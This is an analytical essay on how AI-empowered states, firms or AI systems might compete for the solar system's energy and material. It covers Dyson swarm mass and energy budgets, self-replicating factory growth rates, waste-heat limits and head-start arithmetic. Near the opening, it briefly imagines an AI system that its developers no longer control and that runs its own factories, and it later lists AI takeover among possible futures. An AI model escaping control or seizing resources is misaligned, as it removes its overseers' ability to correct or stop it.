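# Competition for the Solar System's Energy and Matter Among AI-Empowered Actors

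## What the solar system holds and why rivals might compete for it

The solar system holds far more energy and raw material than human industry uses, and nearly all of it lies away from Earth. The Sun radiates about 19 trillion times as much power as humanity consumes, but so far nobody has been able to collect more than a trace of it. Advanced AI could change this if it leads to self-replicating industry, in which machines can, as a group, make copies of themselves from local material and energy. In space, such an industry could grow with little human labour until it used a noticeable part of the Sun's output. States, companies or AI systems might then compete for orbits near Earth, good sites on the Moon and accessible asteroids, and eventually for sunlight.

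An AI-empowered actor is a state, company, small group or AI system whose power rests mainly on advanced AI and the machines it runs. A firm of a few hundred people with the best AI systems and a fleet of robotic factories would qualify. So would an AI system that its developers no longer controlled and that ran its own factories.

Nobody has yet built a factory that copies itself, so people who write about this contest argue from physics, growth economics and historical analogy, of which physics is the firmest.

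### How much energy and how much matter

*Review and viability of a Dyson Swarm*, an engineering study, gives the Sun's output as 3.85 × 10²⁶ watts and human power use in 2019 as 18.35 terawatts (trillion watts). Human use has risen a little since, to roughly 2 × 10¹³ watts today. An earlier version of the study, *Viability of a Dyson Swarm* (2021), gives the sunlight at Earth's distance from the Sun as 1,369 watts per square metre of surface facing the light. Earth presents a disc of about 1.28 × 10¹⁴ square metres to the Sun, so it receives about 1.7 × 10¹⁷ watts. The masses below are standard astronomical values.

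| Quantity | Size | Ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Human energy use | 2 × 10¹³ W | 1 |
| Sunlight reaching Earth | 1.7 × 10¹⁷ W | 8,500 times human use |
| 0.1% of the Sun's output | 3.8 × 10²³ W | 2.2 million times the sunlight reaching Earth; 19 billion times human use |
| The Sun's whole output | 3.8 × 10²⁶ W | 2.2 billion times the sunlight reaching Earth; 19 trillion times human use |
| Asteroid belt | 2.4 × 10²¹ kg | 1 |
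| Moon | 7.3 × 10²² kg | 30 asteroid belts |
| Mercury | 3.3 × 10²³ kg | 4.5 Moons; about 140 asteroid belts |

Earth catches one part in 2.2 billion of the Sun's light. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025), a paper from the research organisation Forethought, gives the share as "around two-billionths", which must be a slip for one two-billionth.

Humanity uses very little even of that. The world's solar panels absorb about 1,200 gigawatts of sunlight and turn 240 of those into electricity, according to the Energy Institute figures in Asimov Press' *The Sunlight Budget of Earth*. The 1,200 gigawatts absorbed is about seven millionths of the sunlight that reaches Earth. Energy use could grow a great deal before anyone had to leave the planet for more. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that the solar energy falling on less than 2% of the oceans or deserts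 would be enough to raise world energy use a hundredfold. This is somewhat generous, because on their own assumptions 2% of the oceans receives about 3.6 × 10¹⁵ watts, or 180 times present use, and panels that convert a fifth of it, as today's do, would deliver a little under 40 times present use.

Heat sets a harder limit. MacAskill and Moorhouse point out that if fusion plants produced half as much power as the sunlight falling on Earth, the planet would warm by tens of degrees, apart from any greenhouse effect. An economy that size would use about 4,000 times as much energy as today's. Beaming the same amount of power down from space would cause the same warming, because that power also ends up as heat. To keep growing past this point, industry would have to put its factories off Earth.

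### Dyson swarms

A Dyson swarm is a very large number of separate solar collectors that orbit the Sun and together catch a sizeable share of its light. It is named after the physicist Freeman Dyson, who discussed such structures in 1960. *Megastructures* (2025), an essay on the interstellar flight website Centauri Dreams, explains why engineers prefer a swarm to the solid shell often shown in popular pictures. A solid structure would be extremely unstable, whereas operators can actively manage separate satellites. The essay treats the satellite constellations already orbiting Earth as a very early, miniature version of a swarm. It also recalls a 1958 MIT plan to put 480 million copper antennas into orbit for military communications, which got as far as two experimental launches.

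A swarm has no natural minimum size, so claims about swarms mean little unless they specify what fraction of the Sun's output is collected. *Viability of a Dyson Swarm* calculates that perfectly efficient collectors at Earth's distance from the Sun could supply all of humanity's present power from 13,500 square kilometres, a square about 116 kilometres on a side. The largest possible swarm would enclose the Sun completely. *Which occurs first*, a forum post whose author bet that a "Dyson sphere" would arrive before a fivefold rise in inflation-adjusted world output, counts the sphere as built once humanity uses 17 exawatts. That is a million times what humanity uses now, but only one part in 22 million of the Sun's output.

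The fraction also determines where the material could come from. In a source list, the educational video channel Kurzgesagt uses a figure of 10²³ kilograms of mirrors for a full swarm at 0.36 of Earth's distance from the Sun, and concludes that builders would have to take apart most of a planet. It prefers Mercury because the planet has no atmosphere and only about a third of Earth's surface gravity. Spread over a whole sphere of that radius, the mirrors would have a mass of 2.7 kilograms per square metre, about the same as aluminium sheet one millimetre thick.

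The asteroid belt has too little material for a full swarm of millimetre-thick mirrors, which would weigh about 40 times as much as the entire belt. The belt has only about a ninth of the mass that MacAskill and Moorhouse give for Earth's continental crust. Jordan Stone, who writes on space governance, favours asteroids and holds that they contain more than enough material for a full swarm. That could be true if the collectors were foil, since the whole belt, spread over the same area as the mirrors, would make a layer of aluminium-like material about 0.024 millimetres thick. But no builder could turn every asteroid into collectors without waste, and only some asteroids are of the metallic and stony kinds that Stone wants to mine. A swarm that catches 0.1% of the Sun's light would need only about 4% of the belt, even with millimetre-thick mirrors.

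Stone also says that this 0.1% would generate 700,000,000 times more energy than Earth. Based on the table, that number is about 300 times too high if Stone means the sunlight reaching Earth. It is too low by a factor of 27 if Stone means human energy use, unless Stone has allowed for losses.

Stone reworked a calculation that Armstrong and Sandberg made in *Eternity in six hours* (2013) for a swarm built out of Mercury. They assumed that collectors would turn a third of the light into usable power and that a tenth of this power, or one thirtieth of the light, would go into launching material off the planet. One thirtieth of 0.1% of the Sun's output, divided by the 18.35 terawatts that humans used in 2019, is 699 million. The match with Stone's figure could be a coincidence, but it suggests that "Earth" means human energy use and that the figure covers only the power available for launching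 material. On the same assumptions, the swarm would generate ten times more in total, about 7 billion times human use. MacAskill and Moorhouse make a similar estimate with a conversion rate of 10% and get more than a billion. On all these readings, the owner of a thousandth of the Sun's light would have vastly more power than everyone on Earth put together.

### Why AI brings the question closer

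At twentieth-century growth rates, quantities like these would not matter until the distant future. The case for considering them now depends on both research and production accelerating.

An intelligence explosion is a period in which AI speeds up AI research so much that capabilities rise very fast. According to MacAskill and Moorhouse, human research effort grows by less than 5% a year, while the effort that AI systems could supply was growing about 25-fold a year when they wrote in March 2025. Developers were running models about ten times more efficiently each year, on about two and a half times as much hardware. This growth barely affects total research effort while AI contributes little of it. Once AI contributes as much as all human researchers, total effort grows at something like the AI rate.

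How much technology all that effort would produce is less certain, because discoveries get harder to make and many researchers working at once duplicate each other's efforts. MacAskill and Moorhouse allow for both effects and calculate that research effort would have to rise about 600-fold over ten years to produce a century's worth of progress in that decade. In their conservative scenario, it rises ten-million-fold. Laboratories, experiments and raw materials would not multiply at that pace, so the argument here relies on judgement. They think abundant AI labour would find ways to make far better use of scarce equipment, and they consider a century of progress in a decade more likely than not.

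An industrial explosion is very fast growth in physical production once robots and AI can build more robots, factories and power plants. Machines have multiplied before without runaway growth because each new machine needed people to run it, and the supply of people grew slowly. If robots can do nearly all skilled manual work, that limit disappears. MacAskill and Moorhouse give the example of a robot that costs $100,000 and replaces a worker paid $50,000 a year. It works almost around the clock, about five times a worker's hours, so it earns its owner some $250,000 a year. After $25,000 of running costs, it pays for a second robot in about six months. Wages would fall as robots became plentiful, so the example describes the start of the process better than its later course. MacAskill and Moorhouse take it as a sign that doubling times, the time a growing stock needs to become twice as large,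 could fall to months.

If human energy use doubled 12 times from its present level, industry's waste heat would make Earth hard to live on. Another 22 doublings would bring energy use to a thousandth of the Sun's output, and ten more would bring it to the whole output. How long each doubling would take in space is harder to determine, and estimates for the entire expansion range from a few years to several decades.

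### Why there would have to be rivals

All this growth might take place under a single owner. A decisive strategic advantage is a lead large enough to let one actor dominate all others if it chooses. If an actor gained one on Earth and used it before industry spread into space, it would have no competitors left and would decide what to do with the Moon, Mercury and the sunlight. Stone therefore sets aside futures in which humanity goes extinct, AI takes over the world, one person or small group takes over, or everybody follows the advice of one benevolent superintelligence. Competition for the solar system would occur in the remaining futures, which have very powerful AI, self-replicating machines and more than one power able to act for itself.

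A world with several rivals may not last long enough to matter. Energy use would have to double thirteen times to equal the sunlight reaching Earth, which leaves a lot of room for one economy to outgrow the rest before anybody needs a swarm. Stone thinks that a country trailing on Earth could overtake the leader by putting its resources into space industry. The argument has some force, but it assumes that the leader would not intervene, and a leader strong enough to win on Earth may well be strong enough to prevent a launch. Nobody can confidently say how likely the competition is to continue beyond Earth, and rivalry there matters in proportion to the chance that nobody has already won on Earth.

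Stone incorporates this condition into a model of three successive contests. The first is for Earth, and an actor wins it by controlling the most powerful AI or by mastering self-replicating machines. If nobody wins, a contest for the Sun follows, in which the decisive asset is a Dyson swarm and, much later, the ability to extract matter from the Sun. If that also ends without a winner, the survivors compete for the galaxy with interstellar spacecraft. Stone compares the contests to a row of valleys where a rolling ball may settle, and gives the first about a 70% share in determining the long-term future and the second nearly all the rest. The division follows the Kardashev scale, which ranks civilisations by whether they command the energy of a planet, a star or a galaxy. Stone concedes that the stages blend into one another. For example, a company could be mining asteroids while governments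 were still fighting over data centres.

MacAskill and Moorhouse approach the same problem from a policy perspective. Their paper lists "grand challenges", developments whose handling would significantly affect the value of present and future life, and includes races to grab offworld resources alongside AI takeover, new weapons and the rights of digital minds. They worry that a country or company could turn a temporary technological lead into a huge and lasting material one. It might come to dominate everyone else without using force, or even without making anyone poorer in absolute terms. States have much less practice in responding to a neighbour that grows a million times richer on resources nobody else was using than in responding to an invasion. A 1967 treaty bars national appropriation of outer space, but how it applies to mining remains in dispute. MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that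 if the law plainly forbade exclusive grabs, other countries would be more likely to step in while they still could.

Their historical example is Russia, which expanded its territory 50-fold between the mid-1500s and 1900, partly through better military technology. They attribute much of Russia's power today to that land. The example supports the claim that early gains can outlast the regimes that made them. It is weaker evidence that resources bring dominance, since Russia's economy is smaller at market exchange rates than that of Germany, which has about a fiftieth of the area. People are needed to work land, and Siberia never had many. Self-replicating industry would remove that obstacle, so a claim on Mercury might be worth more to its holder than Siberia was to the tsars.

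Rivals might compete for the solar system's resources despite their abundance. The Sun's output, divided equally among eight billion people, would give each person more than 2,000 times the power that all of humanity now uses. MacAskill and Moorhouse see hope in this abundance, because leaders who understood how much there is to gain might care much more about securing the total than about enlarging their own share. That is plausible for anyone who wants comfort, health and safety, since each increase in energy benefits them less than the last. It is much less plausible for a government afraid of its neighbour, because security depends on relative strength, and a rival with ten times the industry is just as frightening when both sides have far more energy. Nor does it apply to an actor, human or artificial, whose aims can absorb any amount of energy, such as running as many computations as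 possible. A few actors of either kind would be enough to start a race, even if everyone else would have settled for a share.

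## How fast a Dyson swarm could be built

In the mailing-list post *SPACE*, Bradbury (1999) defended a plan to take Mercury apart in 11 days to make solar collectors. *IRAS-based whole-sky upper limit on Dyson Spheres* (2008), a search for swarms around other stars, estimates that construction would probably take much more than 1,000 years. Nearly all of this disagreement is about the doubling time, because the number of doublings is fairly easy to work out.

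If human energy use grew by 1% a year, each doubling would take 70 years, and the 44 doublings needed to reach the Sun's whole output would take about 3,100 years. Dyson used similar reasoning when he allowed 3,000 to 4,000 years for growth on this scale. The 2008 report also compares a swarm to cathedrals and the Great Wall of China, which took between a hundred and a thousand years to build. But the case for a quick swarm depends on machines that can make more machines from the material they mine, which the builders of those projects did not have.

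### Armstrong and Sandberg's design

Armstrong and Sandberg based their plan on an unpublished analysis by Bradbury. Machines on Mercury launch material into space, factories turn it into collectors, and the collectors beam power back to Mercury for more mining. Most of each collector is a large, thin mirror that focuses sunlight onto a heat engine or solar cells. The collectors orbit at about Mercury's distance from the Sun. A complete sphere at that distance has an area of 4.21 × 10²² square metres. Half of Mercury's mass spread over that area is 3.92 kilograms per square metre, the same as a sheet of iron half a millimetre thick.

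The astronomical inputs are solid, but the ones that set the pace are assumptions.

| Input | Value | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| The Sun's output | 3.8 × 10²⁶ W | Measured |
| Mercury's mass | 3.3 × 10²³ kg | Measured |
| Energy to lift material off Mercury's surface | 9 million joules per kg | Calculated from measurements |
| Share of Mercury fit for collectors | One half | Assumed |
| First solar array | 1 km², on Mercury | Assumed |
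| Share of the collected light that reaches Mercury as usable power | One third | Assumed |
| Share of that power that lifts material | One tenth | Assumed |
| Time from lifting material to a working collector | 5 years | Assumed |

Armstrong and Sandberg's biggest assumption, which they don't quantify, is that any task people can perform can also be automated, including building new factories. They think a major government could set up a small mining operation on Mercury today, at great cost, and they treat their plan as a fully automated version of that.

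At Mercury's distance from the Sun, a collector can supply enough energy in about 40 hours to lift the material for another collector of the same size. Each square metre receives about 9,000 watts, of which 300 go into lifting. Since half the material is waste, each new square metre requires 7.8 kilograms of lifted rock and metal. Mercury's gravitational binding energy, the energy needed to pull all of the planet's matter apart against its own gravity, is 1.8 × 10³⁰ joules, which the Sun radiates in 79 minutes. This averages 5.5 million joules per kilogram, less than the figure in the table because gravity weakens as the planet shrinks.

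On these assumptions, Armstrong and Sandberg find that dismantling Mercury would take 31 years and 85 days, with most of the mass leaving in the last four years. When the planet was gone, only about half a percent of the collectors would be working. The last material to leave would need another five years of processing, so the swarm would be complete after about 36 years.

### Why the five-year lag is not a doubling time

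In a reply to a reader, Stone mistakenly called the five-year construction time "essentially the doubling time". Growing from one square kilometre of collectors to 4.2 × 10¹⁶ takes about 55 doublings, or 276 years at five years each. To finish in 36 years, a swarm would have to double about every eight months.

The reason is that a collector does not stop after lifting enough material for one replacement. While the first batch is in processing, the same collector goes on lifting, and in five years it sends up enough for about 1,100 more. If A(t) is the area at work after t years, the assumptions in the table amount to

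A′(t) = 222 × A(t − 5),

where 222 is the number of 40-hour periods in a year. Steady growth at a rate r then has to satisfy r = 222 × e^(−5r). The solution is r ≈ 1.07 per year, which means a doubling every 7.8 months. Worked forward from the first square kilometre, the equation empties Mercury in just under 33 years, close enough to the published 31 for a calculation that uses the average lifting energy throughout.

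The lag still matters a great deal, as the same equation shows when solved for other values.

| Time from lifting to working collector | Doubling time | Time for 55 doublings |
|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 14 months | 65 years |
| 5 years | 8 months | 36 years |
| 1 year | 2 months | 9.5 years |
| 1 month | 10 days | 18 months |

Efficiency matters much less, since halving the usable power lengthens construction only from 36 years to 40. This is why Armstrong and Sandberg could be vague about losses, and why they say the details are not very important as long as the feedback loop works at all.

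The eight-month doubling time also means that most of the construction would happen near the end. Four years contain six doublings, so the project would remove more than 98% of Mercury's mass in its last four years. The swarm would catch a thousandth of the Sun's light ten doublings before it was complete, or about 30 years into a 36-year project. Almost all of the planet would remain after 20 years, and this slow beginning makes a head start potentially valuable.

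The schedule also starts more slowly than it has to. *Disassembling Mercury at High Temperature*, an undated blog post, points out that builders could cover Mercury with solar panels before launching anything. The post underestimates the sunlight available there at 6.5 × 10¹⁵ watts. At the intensity it gives, Mercury's disc receives about 1.7 × 10¹⁷ watts, and Armstrong and Sandberg's collectors would take some 18 years to supply that much.

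### Starting from a million tonnes of machines

One can also count machines instead of collectors. Suppose a space industry begins with a million tonnes (10⁹ kilograms) of equipment and grows until it has used all 3.3 × 10²³ kilograms of Mercury. Its mass must grow by a factor of 3.3 × 10¹⁴, which takes about 48 doublings. The size of the first shipment makes little difference, since starting with a thousand tonnes instead of a million adds only ten doublings.

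| Doubling time | An example of that speed | Time for 48 doublings |
|---|---|---|
| 2 days | Duckweed | 3 months |
| 1 month | A reader's suggestion to Stone | 4 years |
| 8 months | Armstrong and Sandberg's swarm | 32 years |
| 1 year | | 48 years |
| 500 years | A self-copying probe designed in 1980 | 24,000 years |

The duckweed figure comes from *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, in which MacAskill and Moorhouse use living things to show how fast copying can go. Some duckweeds double their mass in less than 48 hours, and one bacterium reportedly doubles in under ten minutes. MacAskill and Moorhouse add that engineers, unlike evolution, can accept a short-term loss to build something that brings benefits later. The biological examples show that physics permits very fast copying, but they provide little evidence of how fast factories could copy themselves. Duckweed floats in water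 with its nutrients already dissolved, while a factory on Mercury would have to extract metals from rock and also make motors, sensors and computer chips.

The 1980 probe, which Armstrong and Sandberg cite as a deliberately conservative design, would have needed 500 years to copy itself, largely because it gathered fusion fuel slowly. A solar-powered factory would avoid that delay. Still, the detailed probe design was about 750 times slower than the swarm.

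### Waste heat

Getting rid of heat is hard, even if energy may be plentiful. Any power that reaches Mercury and does not leave with the launched material ends up as heat, and a planet without an atmosphere can lose heat only by radiating it. In the last four years of Armstrong and Sandberg's schedule, lifting the material alone would take an average of 1.4 × 10²² watts. If the machinery wasted the same amount, Mercury's surface would have to reach about 7,600 kelvin, hotter than the surface of the Sun, to radiate the waste heat.

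*Disassembling Mercury at High Temperature* compares temperatures like these with what machines can survive. It lists tantalum hafnium carbide as the material with the highest melting point, about 4,000 kelvin. Iron and silicate rock melt at around 2,000 kelvin and boil at around 3,000. The next table uses the post's assumption that every joule spent on lifting produces one joule of heat.

| Surface temperature | Heat Mercury can radiate | Time to supply the binding energy |
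|---|---|---|
| 1,000 K | 4.2 × 10¹⁸ W | 13,000 years |
| 2,000 K | 6.8 × 10¹⁹ W | 840 years |
| 3,000 K | 3.4 × 10²⁰ W | 170 years |
| 4,000 K | 1.1 × 10²¹ W | 52 years |

According to the post, the project would reach these limits after around two decades, and power could not keep growing after that. The post describes several possible workarounds, including tungsten barges that float on lava and a giant metal scoop that catches rock thrown up from the surface, but considers most of them unpromising. Storing the heat inside the planet would not work, because at full solar power Mercury would melt completely in a few hours.

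Bradbury answered the same objection in a follow-up post, *Planetary Dismantlement* (1999). He argued that everything depends on how efficiently machines convert the incoming power, and he suggested beaming it down with single-colour lasers. Better conversion helps, but to take Mercury apart in 11 days while keeping the surface below about 2,600 kelvin, the machinery could lose no more than one part in 10,000 of the energy it put into lifting.

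A critic on an online forum went further and argued that Armstrong and Sandberg's plan breaks the second law of thermodynamics, since no arrangement of mirrors can make a target hotter than the Sun's surface. That limit applies to mirrors, which could deliver at most about 5 × 10²¹ watts to Mercury. (The critic's own figure was millions of times lower.) It doesn't apply to collectors that turn sunlight into electricity and then send microwaves or laser light, because the heat they shed into space carries away enough entropy to allow the concentration. One of the paper's two authors gave essentially this answer, but agreed that waste heat could slow down concentrated mining. The critic then objected to the heating of the receivers instead, which is a better objection.

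Launching so much material would be a problem even for machines that produced no heat, and energy calculations don't account for it. In the final eight months of mining, when half the planet has to be removed, the machines would have to launch more than 100 kilograms per second from every square metre of Mercury's surface. The material would need a speed of about 3.4 kilometres per second at first, and less as the planet shrank and its gravity weakened.

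### Lighter collectors

A full swarm would not require taking apart all of Mercury, however. An iron film 0.001 millimetres thick, large enough for a full swarm at Mercury's distance, has only a thousandth of the planet's mass. Armstrong and Sandberg think the likeliest collector is a film about that thick on a frame of struts, and space agencies have already flown solar sails a few thousandths of a millimetre thick. The heat problem suggests that dismantling planets is the more daring assumption, although Armstrong called it the conservative one in a talk because the alternative he had in mind was super-materials that would make it unnecessary.

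*Micron-Scale Technosignatures* (2026) puts the minimum mass of a collector at 0.8 grams per square metre, because sunlight would push anything lighter away from the Sun more strongly than gravity pulls it in. A full swarm of collectors this light at Earth's distance from the Sun would have a mass of about 2 × 10²⁰ kilograms, and a closer swarm would need even less. Dyson's original version needed about as much mass as Jupiter, which is millions of times more. Taking Jupiter apart would use as much energy as the Sun emits in around 800 years, which partly explains why early writers expected construction to take so long.

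Lighter collectors would make the delay from waste heat tolerable. If Mercury's surface stayed at 1,000 kelvin, machines could lift a thousandth of the planet in about 22 years, again assuming one joule wasted for each joule of lifting. If half of that material were usable, builders could catch about half of the Sun's light with foil, but only a thousandth of it with heavy mirrors.

Foil mirrors still need something to turn the light into power. Peters (2025), in *The photovoltaic Dyson sphere*, found that a partial sphere of silicon solar cells, which work badly when hot, could turn 4% of the Sun's output into electricity at 2.13 times Earth's distance from the Sun. It would take 1.3 × 10²³ kilograms of silicon, which is about 40% of Mercury's mass and more than 50 times the mass of the asteroid belt. Mirrors that concentrate light on a small number of engines would need far less material,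 but the engines would have to shed a lot of heat in a small space.

The swarm's distance from the Sun also affects Earth. Peters concluded that a full photovoltaic sphere would have to lie beyond Earth's orbit for life on Earth to survive, and that even the partial one would warm the planet by a little under 3 degrees. A complete swarm at Mercury's distance, like Armstrong and Sandberg's, would block Earth's sunlight unless its owners left gaps.

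Builders would also have to keep the collectors from hitting each other. According to *Ground to Dust* (2025), collisions become harder to avoid as collectors become larger and more numerous, and a full swarm needs enough of them to cover the star in every direction. *Stellar engines and Dyson bubbles can be stable* (2026) describes a partial remedy in which reflectors use the pressure of sunlight to stay in orbits on stacked, parallel planes, so their paths do not cross as they do in a swarm of tilted orbits. It also finds that suitably shaped reflectors could keep facing the right way without active control. Both results would make a swarm easier to run, but neither establishes how quickly builders could safely fill those orbits.

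### Asteroids, propellant and scarce elements

Stone thinks builders are unlikely to take Mercury apart and would mine asteroids instead. An asteroid 100 kilometres across has an escape speed of only about 60 metres per second, so lifting a kilogram off it takes roughly one five-thousandth of the energy needed on Mercury. Thousands of asteroids also have far more surface for radiating heat, relative to the work of dismantling them, than one planet does. Armstrong and Sandberg's paper proposed dismantling Mercury, but years later one of them wrote that the largest asteroids would be enough with light foil collectors.

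However, sunlight in the middle of the belt is about 48 times weaker than at Mercury, so early growth there would have much less power. Moving material inward to Earth's distance from the Sun requires a total speed change of around 11 kilometres per second. An ion thruster with an exhaust speed of 30 kilometres per second would use about 0.44 kilograms of propellant for every kilogram delivered. Stone suggests that argon for such thrusters might be the limiting material. Delivering even the lightest full swarm this way would take more than 1,000 times the argon in Earth's atmosphere, so these thrusters could serve only the early stages. The thin collectors of the lightest swarm could instead sail inward on sunlight, but heavier machinery would need launchers that throw it or engines that run on common rock.

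Other elements could run short in the same way. MacAskill and Moorhouse put Earth's copper at 6.58 billion tonnes, counting reserves, other known deposits and estimated undiscovered ones. If copper made up 1% of the machines in the million-tonne example, that supply would run out after 19 of the 48 doublings. Builders could replace much of the copper with aluminium, which makes up about 7% of Mercury's crust. The rarer elements in computer chips would be harder to replace.

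### Factories that can copy themselves

A factory's closure is the degree to which it can make its own parts and materials. Small gaps in closure become serious after many doublings. If just one millionth of the machinery's mass had to come from Earth, an industry that had reached 10¹⁷ kilograms, after only about 27 of its 48 doublings, would have needed 100 million tonnes of supplies, or a million launches of 100 tonnes each.

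*Technosignatures of Self-Replicating Probes in the Solar System* (2025) proposes to close the gaps through simple design. Its lunar factories would recycle their chemicals, avoid exotic materials where possible and put common minerals to many uses. Even so, the design reaches full material closure only by adding supplies from asteroids. It favours nuclear fission for power, with fuel from the Moon, because reactors keep working through the lunar night. Such simple machines might copy themselves reliably, but it is unclear whether they could also make the many good computer chips that a self-running industry would need.

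Current plans for manufacturing in space are very small by comparison. *Sustained Habitation Beyond Earth* (2026) examines an initial set of production equipment that draws 64 kilowatts. At published rates, the equipment would make 24.5 tonnes a year, using 16 kilowatt-hours per kilogram. If the printers run at a fifth of their planned speed, sunlight is available less often and a fifth of the output fails inspection, production falls to 2.2 tonnes a year and energy use rises to 101 kilowatt-hours per kilogram. According to the study, it is credible that engineers could combine existing techniques over the next few decades into a system that makes a limited range of products. An industry that ran unattended would also have to replace its own precision hardware and measuring equipment.

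These figures allow a rough check of Armstrong and Sandberg's energy budget. Their model does set aside energy for refining, although Stone objects that it doesn't. The plan starts with about 45 kilowatt-hours per kilogram of finished collector for refining, manufacture and losses. That is almost three times the equipment's published energy use, but less than half of what the pessimistic case requires. Halving the power adds only four years, so energy needs of this size would not ruin the schedule. The model's more serious omission is the mass of the mines, launchers and factories and the time it would take to build them.

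*Guided Self Replicating Factory for Colonization of Solar System* (2021) proposes factories on Mercury, on Mars or in the asteroid belt that astronauts supervise closely. It describes a fully robotic version as beyond current abilities and possibly something that only a civilisation with a Dyson swarm could build. If only such a civilisation could build one, the fast schedules would be circular, because they need fully robotic factories to build the swarm. Rapid progress in AI makes the paper's pessimism about control and supervision look dated, but better software alone does not produce a chip factory that runs on lunar rock.

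### Estimates of the total time

In *Viability of a Dyson Swarm as a Form of Dyson Sphere*, Smith (2021) presents the most cautious of the detailed plans and chooses Mars over Mercury. A spacecraft needs a speed change of 12.58 kilometres per second to enter orbit around Mercury, but only 2.83 around Mars. Mercury's surface temperature ranges from −170 to 449 degrees Celsius, and its crust is only about 1% iron because most of the planet's iron is in the core. The lack of iron in the crust is a difficulty for Armstrong and Sandberg's plan, which uses collectors made mainly of iron, and they concede that the first ones might have to be made of something else. However, a collector at Mars needs 23 times the area to catch as much light as one at Mercury.

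Smith's machines would build 5.5 billion satellites on Mars and launch them with electromagnetic accelerators. Smith estimates that construction could begin by 2040 and that within fifty years the satellites would supply as much power as humanity used in 2019. Armstrong and Sandberg's collectors would pass that level after ten or eleven years, with 44 doublings remaining.

Stone expects construction to start between 2035 and 2060 and to take 20 to 60 years. When a reader asked where that range came from, Stone admitted the post did not justify it well and called it a subjective opinion. It rests mostly on an unpublished reworking of Armstrong and Sandberg's model, with asteroids in place of Mercury, orbits closer to the Sun, refining costs and different construction times. Stone was still working on the model and worried about publicising how easy a swarm might be to build. Nobody else can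 check the result, so it deserves less weight than the published calculations, even if those have faults.

The range is also hard to reconcile with Stone's other remarks. Stone suspects that advanced robots could turn asteroid material into collectors within days or weeks. With a lag of two weeks, the swarm would be complete in less than a year according to the equation above. The 20-year minimum must therefore come from another limit, and the candidates Stone mentions are propellant and rare materials for onboard computers.

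One reader thought the 20-year estimate was far too long, because machines that doubled every month could dismantle Mercury in about four years if heat were no obstacle. Another thought the whole timetable was unrealistic, because most of the technology does not exist and the small groups working on parts of it are short of money. This reader compared the gap between today's research and a self-copying factory in deep space to the gap between a medieval blacksmith and a modern battery plant, and thought that closing it quickly would take a larger effort than the Apollo programme.

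The two objections are compatible, because the first is about how fast an industry would grow once it could copy itself, and the second is about how long it would take to build the first such industry. Once that industry exists, capturing a thousandth of the Sun's output within a few decades looks plausible, since this avoids the worst of the heat problem and needs no doubling time shorter than about a year. There is very little evidence about when the first working factory could be built, and a twenty-year error in that date would matter more than most refinements to the growth model.

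## Whether starting first gives a lasting lead

Rivals are unlikely to build their first self-copying factories on the same day. A first-mover advantage is a benefit that comes from starting earlier, not from being better at the task. In space, some writers think, it could be large enough to settle who ends up with most of the solar system. Their argument runs as follows:

1. Space industry grows exponentially, with a short doubling time, until it runs out of sunlight or material.
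2. Rivals cannot start, or copy the leader, for some months or years.
3. The leader's head start in time becomes a lead in size.
4. An actor that is much larger than the others can control them.

In 80,000 Hours' *Carl Shulman on the economy and national security after AGI (Part 1)*, a 2024 podcast interview, the researcher Carl Shulman imagined a state releasing robotic machinery that copies itself. If the machinery doubles 12 times in a year, the state ends the year with 4,096 times as much. Rivals who needed about a year to match the technology might find the first state's robots already on the Moon and all the asteroids, and would lack the industry to push them out. Asked by the interviewer, Rob Wiblin, Shulman said a one-year head start could be enough to claim most of the available resources. He thought the gap could last forever, because natural resources would by then limit growth,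 and copying the leader's technology would not give a rival the asteroids the leader had already claimed.

### What a head start is worth

Suppose two actors begin with the same amount of machinery and double it in the same time d, but one starts earlier by a time L. When the second actor starts, the first has already completed L/d doublings and is 2^(L/d) times as large. From then on both grow at the same rate, so the ratio never changes. Once they have used up a finite stock of material or sunlight between them, the first actor's share is

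2^(L/d) / (1 + 2^(L/d)).

The size of the stock makes no difference. Only the number of doublings in the head start matters.

| Doubling time | 1-month lead | 6-month lead | 1-year lead | 5-year lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 51% | 59% | 67% | 97% |
| 8 months | 52% | 63% | 74% | 99.5% |
| 3 months | 56% | 80% | 94% | over 99.99% |
| 1 month | 67% | 98% | 99.98% | over 99.99% |

A six-month lead could therefore mean a modest majority or something close to a monopoly. Shulman expects short doubling times and argues from prices. An AI chip costs about $30,000, which a professional paid $100 an hour earns in 300 hours, so a chip that did such work would soon earn enough to buy another. He makes a similar case for industrial robots, as MacAskill and Moorhouse do. In sunny places, the best solar panels generate as much energy as was used to make them in about eight months. Shulman thinks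 that with another large round of improvement, energy production could double every month.

Fast expansion requires more than these payback times suggest, because someone has to build the factories too. Shulman points out that in 2022 the chipmaker TSMC had revenue of about $70 billion and plant and equipment worth about $100 billion. He argues, though, that AI labour would be valuable enough to cover much higher chip prices. That may be right for chips on Earth, but a whole industry cannot keep doubling faster than its slowest essential part, and a factory on an asteroid would have no suppliers nearby. The one-month row is possible, but there is much less evidence for it than for the rows above.

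Distance is a problem for Shulman's example as well. A million tonnes of machines, multiplied by 4,096, comes to about 4 billion tonnes. That is less than two billionths of the asteroid belt's mass, but enough to put 4,000 tonnes on each of a million asteroids, so a leader could occupy the belt long before it could use it. But the most fuel-efficient trip from Earth to the middle of the belt takes about 15 months, longer than the entire head start. Unless the leader had much faster ships, its rivals would have caught up technologically before its first machines arrived.

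### The price of catching up

A late starter can catch up by starting with more collectors. Stone calculates that a leader's collectors would cover about 80 times their original area after four years and about 150 times after five, so a rival starting then would need that many times the leader's original area to match it. If the leader had spent $500 million on its first collectors, a rival who started after four years would need to spend $40 billion.

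Growing 80-fold in four years means doubling every 7.6 months, and growing 150-fold in five years means doubling every 8.3 months. Both are close to the eight months that follow from Armstrong and Sandberg's assumptions. But the area does not quite double between the fourth and fifth years, so growth in Stone's unpublished model is not steady at this stage.

Stone suspects that building and launching $40 billion worth of collectors might take so long that the rival could never catch up. A large state could afford the collectors, since the Apollo programme cost more than five times as much after inflation. With an eight-month doubling time, the cost of catching up would pass $2 trillion after eight years and $16 trillion after ten, so attentive rivals would have several years to respond. With a one-month doubling time, it would pass $2 trillion after one year.

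These calculations also assume that the rival does not grow while the leader does. If the rival's economy on Earth doubled as fast as the leader's collectors, the share of its output needed to catch up would stay constant.

Stone also says that the leader would have about five times as much energy as its rival after 36 years, when the swarm is nearly complete. The factor of 80 is a different comparison, between the leader after four years and the same leader at launch. If both actors have the same doubling time, the ratio between them stays constant, so a leader that is five times larger near the end was also five times larger when its rival started. At eight months per doubling, that corresponds to a head start of about 19 months. A four-year head start would have kept the ratio at roughly 80 to one.

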